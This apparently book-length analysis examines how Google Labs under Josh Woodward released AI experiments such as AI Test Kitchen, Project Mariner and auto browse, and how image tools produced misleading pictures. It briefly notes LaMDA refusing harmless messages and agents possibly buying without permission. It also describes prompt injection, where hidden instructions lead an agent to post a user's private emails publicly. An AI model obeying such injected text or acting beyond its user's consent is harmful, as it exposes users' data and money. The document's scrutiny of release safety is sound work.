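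According to Huxiu, Woodward thinks it is still undecided whether people will use one app that does everything, ten thousand separate products, or software that an AI agent makes to order for each person. Labs is exploring more than one of these. A single app would favour Gemini and many separate products would favour Labs, so he has some reason to keep both options open. But NotebookLM's new name, Gemini Notebook, already shows the larger product's influence.

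## What Woodward says about releasing experiments that could do harm

A company can reduce the harm an unfinished product does by limiting what people can ask of it, releasing it to fewer people, or testing it on its own staff first. Woodward has worked on releases of each kind, and he is more specific when he discusses those products than when he talks about responsibility in general.

### Narrow tasks in AI Test Kitchen

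AI Test Kitchen, which gave the public its first access to LaMDA, opened in August 2022 to small groups of Android users in the United States, according to Engadget's *Google is taking reservations to talk to its supposedly-sentient chatbot*. Woodward announced it in a post he wrote with Tris Warkentin of Google Research. It had three demos. In "Imagine It", users named a place and explored it with LaMDA's help. In "List It", they gave a goal, and LaMDA broke it into smaller tasks. In the third, they could chat freely about dogs, and LaMDA was supposed to stay on that topic even if they tried to change it.

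By then Google had tested LaMDA internally for a year and had asked some of its product experts to attack it. ZDNet's *Google opens up its experimental AI chatbot for public testing* quotes Warkentin and Woodward as saying that these experts found "additional harmful, yet subtle, outputs". Google (2022) described these outputs when it opened the app in New Zealand that October. LaMDA sometimes did not answer harmless messages because it could not tell them from hostile ones, and it could stereotype people by gender or cultural background. Google added filters for sexual, hateful, violent and illegal material and for personal information. It said these and other protections had "minimised the risk, but not eliminated it", and it asked users to rate each reply as nice, offensive, off topic or untrue.

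According to The Verge's *Google's text-to-image AI model Imagen*, Woodward said Google wanted to use the app to get the public's feedback on its AI systems and to learn how people would break them. He doesn't mention the second purpose in his later account of the 50-to-100-day sprint, where early users mainly show a team whether anyone wants its product.

Woodward was reluctant to tell The Verge how people had broken LaMDA, but said it had trouble describing places. His example was Tulsa, Oklahoma, where white mobs attacked a prosperous Black district in 1921. Someone could enter "Tulsa", he said, and the model "might not even reference that". He expected the same problem with places around the world.

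The example is good because a filter would not catch it. A cheerful description of Tulsa contains no banned word and may contain no false statement. The ratings would probably miss it too, since a user who has never heard of the massacre has no reason to mark the reply as offensive or untrue. The testers have to include someone who knows the city's history and thinks of trying it. Woodward said the app's users were active and opinionated and that the app had reached researchers and policymakers, which would have helped in finding such cases.

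Narrow tasks also limit what a company can learn. The app's Imagen demos, in which users designed themed city buildings or dressed a small monster, could not do much harm. But the Imagen team's documented worries were about pictures of people, and Google could not learn from these demos how the model draws people. Google's trouble with Gemini's images of people in 2024 came from the kind of request these demos had excluded.

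### Mariner's blunt rules

Project Mariner was riskier because it could take actions. Woodward told Sequoia Capital that the team wanted to find out what would happen, "good and bad", if a model controlled someone's browser. The version for trusted testers was not allowed to buy anything or agree to a website's terms of service. Woodward called these rules "very blunt".

Google described Mariner a little differently at its launch in December 2024. According to MediaPost's *Google Tests Project Mariner*, Mariner could fill a shopping basket, but the user had to confirm the purchase. It could also type, scroll and click only in the active browser tab. The two accounts may describe the same behaviour, if Woodward counts a purchase the user confirms as one the user makes. But a ban on purchases is safer than a confirmation step, because people who see many confirmation requests get used to clicking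 yes.

Woodward considered two problems unsolved in March 2025. The first was that models still had difficulty pointing to an exact position on the screen, which matters when "cancel" and "confirm" are side by side. The second was deciding when to involve the user. One person might want to hear about every purchase, while another might let the agent spend $5 "but nothing more than that". He thought such finer controls needed serious research into how people and computers work together, and he said no company's browser agent had them yet.

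Mariner later became available to adults in the United States who subscribed to AI Ultra, one of Google's paid plans. By then it could run up to ten tasks at once on remote computers, according to Google's *How to use Project Mariner*. Google designed it to ask for confirmation before completing a payment or accepting terms, to refuse certain harmful tasks, and to hand control back to the user when a site required a password or card details. Google warned that these features "may not always function as anticipated" and told users to supervise Mariner closely when a mistake could have consequences.

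The warning was honest, but the product had become harder to supervise. A tester in December 2024 could watch Mariner click through a single tab, while a subscriber running ten tasks had to follow all of them. Much of the appeal of such an agent is that its user can do something else while it works, so Google's advice was less useful to people who took fuller advantage of the product.

Google shut Mariner down on 4 May 2026 and moved its technology into Gemini Agent and AI Mode, according to *Google shuts down Project Mariner* (Roth, 2026). Android Authority's *Google quietly kills Project Mariner as the AI agent race shifts gears* (2026) adds that many of its features were going into the Gemini API, which outside developers use. By Woodward's definition, this is roughly a graduation. Because the technology is moving into these products, whatever Labs learned about Mariner's faults now matters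 to many more people than used the prototype.

Google has since published a fuller answer to his question about when to involve the user, but for a different product, a Gemini in Chrome feature called auto browse that carries out tasks on websites. *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* sorts actions by how much the user has to do. The agent may ask users to take over to finish a payment, accept terms or create an account. It aims to ask for confirmation before it sends a message, changes the user's data, submits a form or opens a site with highly sensitive health or financial information. It needs permission to sign in with a saved password.

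That is much more specific than "don't buy anything", but Google lists no spending limit like Woodward's $5. Google also says that the agent might complete a purchase without permission, and that "You're responsible for Gemini's actions during a task", including mistakes. Accepting that risk for the convenience is reasonable for users who have read the help page, but those who haven't would probably be surprised to learn they had accepted it.

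### From the staff's data to everyone's

Labs was more cautious with personal data, at first experimenting mostly with its own staff's data. Woodward told Sequoia Capital that using his own data made him feel as if he had "a second brain". The Gemini app now offers the public something similar, called Personal Intelligence. Labs has its own personal products, including CC, a household agent. Its website also lists Dreambeans, which collects stories each day about whatever matters most to the user.

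Testing on staff addresses only part of the consent problem. A Labs employee can agree to let a model read their email, but the inbox also contains messages from people who haven't agreed. This was a minor problem when the test involved a few dozen colleagues. In a consumer product, the model may read messages from anyone who writes to a user, and those senders have no way to opt out.

Staff are also unlikely to attack each other, but an outsider might, and the danger grows when an assistant that knows about its user can also browse the web. Google warns auto browse users about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for an AI agent in a web page, email or document. The agent may treat them as its user's instructions. Google's examples include an agent that takes private information from someone's emails and posts it on a public website. Even without an attack, auto browse may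 use data from connected apps and share it with the sites it visits.

Google's main controls let users manage which apps they connect and what they share, and restrict the agent to sites and actions relevant to the task. Google also tells users to be especially watchful when connected apps are involved. Letting users choose which apps to connect helps with Woodward's worry that people would feel they were giving their data away. It helps less with prompt injection, because users who are tricked have usually made a sensible choice.

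In late 2025 Woodward told Thomas that Gemini 3, then Google's new model, would pause for the user's input "before proceeding at critical steps". He said the goal was to make complex tasks easier while keeping people "informed and in charge". This is his clearest public statement of how an AI agent should behave, and it matches what Google publishes about auto browse. But someone has to decide which steps are critical, and a model can fail to recognise one.

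### Values and release rules

Woodward's most general remarks on harm came at the end of the Sequoia Capital interview, when the hosts asked for any other contrarian opinions. He urged people to think about "the values you're building into your company", because some of the tools companies are now making will shape the generations that follow. He said technology in Silicon Valley can change things "for good or bad", and that builders should consider the downstream consequences. He asked whether builders were trying to replace people or amplify human creativity, and said he favored amplifying it.

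He applied this to video, where it makes sense. Labs talks about lowering the bar and raising the ceiling, meaning that beginners should be able to make something and professionals to make something better. Labs also brought in musicians and consulted filmmakers, so the principle has somewhat influenced who takes part in the work.

The idea of amplification is harder to apply to Mariner. The salespeople who wanted it to do their updates after each call might spend the saved time with customers, or their employer might decide it needed fewer salespeople. Labs can design a tool with amplification in mind, but the company that buys it decides what happens to the staff.

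These are principles for builders, and Woodward doesn't turn them into rules about when to release. A release rule would specify who makes the decision and what finding stops a launch, such as an agent buying something without permission in more than a certain share of tests. The bans on purchases and on accepting terms were rules, but they governed what Mariner could do after its release. In the one halted launch he has described in detail, a Gemini team dropped a feature because the people who tried it weren't excited. He has given no comparable example of a team that stopped because a popular feature was dangerous.

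He may well have some. A manager has good reasons not to describe dangerous prototypes on a podcast, and he was already careful with The Verge in 2022. But his colleagues seem comfortable releasing things early. According to Sequoia Capital's *Google I/O Afterparty*, members of the Labs team acknowledged they had often been "too early", releasing research prototypes before the technology could do what they had in mind. Sequoia Capital presents this as a good strategy because the team learns and is well placed when the models improve, and that is probably right for a product that is only dull or clumsy.

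### Realistic pictures

Generated pictures cause a different problem, because they can do more harm as they get better. Woodward anticipated some of this in March 2025, when he named "veracity and truth", and the question of what is real, among the subjects that deserved more attention in AI. In the same interview, he looked forward to entertainment with voice cloning and convincing lip movements, and to video that took less money, time and skill to make. The same capabilities also help people who want to make fakes.

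Google released Nano Banana Pro, an improved version of its image tool, on 20 November 2025. Less than two weeks later, Chomnalez and Rubinson (2025), in *Google’s New AI Image Generator Is a Misinformation Superspreader*, reported a test for NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources. They asked for images to support 30 false claims about politicians, public health and well-known brands, and the tool produced all 30. The Verge's *Google’s Nano Banana Pro generates excellent conspiracy fuel* describes how reporters easily got the Gemini app to make images of a second gunman at the assassination of John F. Kennedy, the White House on fire, and Mickey Mouse flying a plane into the Twin Towers.

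Critics also objected that the tool's pictures of aid workers showed white rescuers helping Black people in need. Researchers writing in The Elephant recalled that in August 2023 they had published examples of the same "white saviour" images from Midjourney, a competing product. Google therefore had more than two years' notice of the problem. In 2024, Google had paused Gemini's pictures of people because of nearly the opposite fault, which was varying people's appearance where it didn't fit the scene. A fixed instruction to vary appearance is a poor remedy for either fault, since the right choice depends on the scene.

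The third case involved Google Earth, which journalists and researchers had long used to check where photographs were taken and to expose false footage. In August 2026 Google added Nano Banana 2, which let people alter satellite pictures by describing a change. The Federation of American Scientists, a group that works on science and security, gave examples of what someone could add: a nuclear plant melting down, an airport on fire, or a bomb crater in a war zone. Google withdrew the feature a day after its rollout, according to *Google quietly discontinues its Earth AI feature a day after its rollout* (Hong, 2026).

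Google replied that the generated pictures had watermarks and were not visible to others in the main version of Google Earth. Axios' *Google yanks satellite image editor after deepfake outcry* (2026) reports that Google said it was "rolling back" the feature while it worked on "stronger guardrails". Google had earlier said that anyone unsure about a picture could ask the Gemini app or Google Lens to look for the watermark. Federation of American Scientists' *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* counters that researchers quickly disproved this, and that a casual viewer would not check anyway. The second point is more important, because even a perfect watermark does not help a person who sees a fake picture of a burning airport on social media and has no reason to doubt it.

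None of these was a Labs experiment. The Nano Banana Pro pictures came from the Gemini app, which Woodward was running by then, so he has some responsibility for them that he did not have for the 2024 episode. The satellite feature belonged to Google Earth. But Labs has its own tools for realistic media, including Flow for video, so it faces the same question of what to refuse.

### What early users can miss

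These cases suggest that Google could have found some of the worst problems without a public release. Chomnalez and Rubinson needed 30 requests, which a small team could make in an afternoon before launch, and it doesn't take many users to find a fault that appears every time. It is not publicly known whether Google ran such a test and accepted the result, or never ran one.

Early release is more useful for harms that nobody thought to test for, but it finds only the fairly common ones. Suppose that a fault in an experiment seriously harms one user in every 100,000, and that 10,000 people try it. There is about a 90 per cent chance that none of them will be harmed, so the team will most likely see nothing wrong. If Google then put the same feature into a product with a billion users, it would seriously harm about 10,000 people.

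The team would need around 300,000 users for a 95 per cent chance that the harm occurred at least once, and about three people would be harmed. That is a fair argument for expanding in stages, because harming three people is much better than harming 10,000. But the team would hear about the harm this early only if every victim told Google. If only one in ten does, the team needs about three million users for the same chance of hearing about it, and by then about 30 people have been harmed. Gemini Notebook, formerly NotebookLM, had more than 30 million users by July 2026, according to AI Engineer, which is enough to reveal a fault this rare, but a new experiment with a waiting list has too few.

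The calculation treats harm as a random accident, which is reasonable for a browser agent that clicks the wrong button but not for deliberate misuse. A few hundred testers who try hard to break a product can find a weakness that 10,000 contented users never would, so Woodward's second purpose for AI Test Kitchen was a good one. But someone planning a fraud has little reason to join an early test and reveal the method to Google.

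User feedback also misses people who are harmed by a tool but don't use it, such as the person in a faked picture or the family that panics over a false satellite image. Someone who makes a convincing fake gets what they asked for, so they may well rate the tool highly. The tool would also pass Woodward's test of watching the customer's eyes.

Outsiders caught the Google Earth feature within a day, but many of them were researchers and journalists who already routinely checked satellite pictures. A private person whose neighbour fakes a photograph of them has no such group to catch it, and may not learn which company's tool made it.
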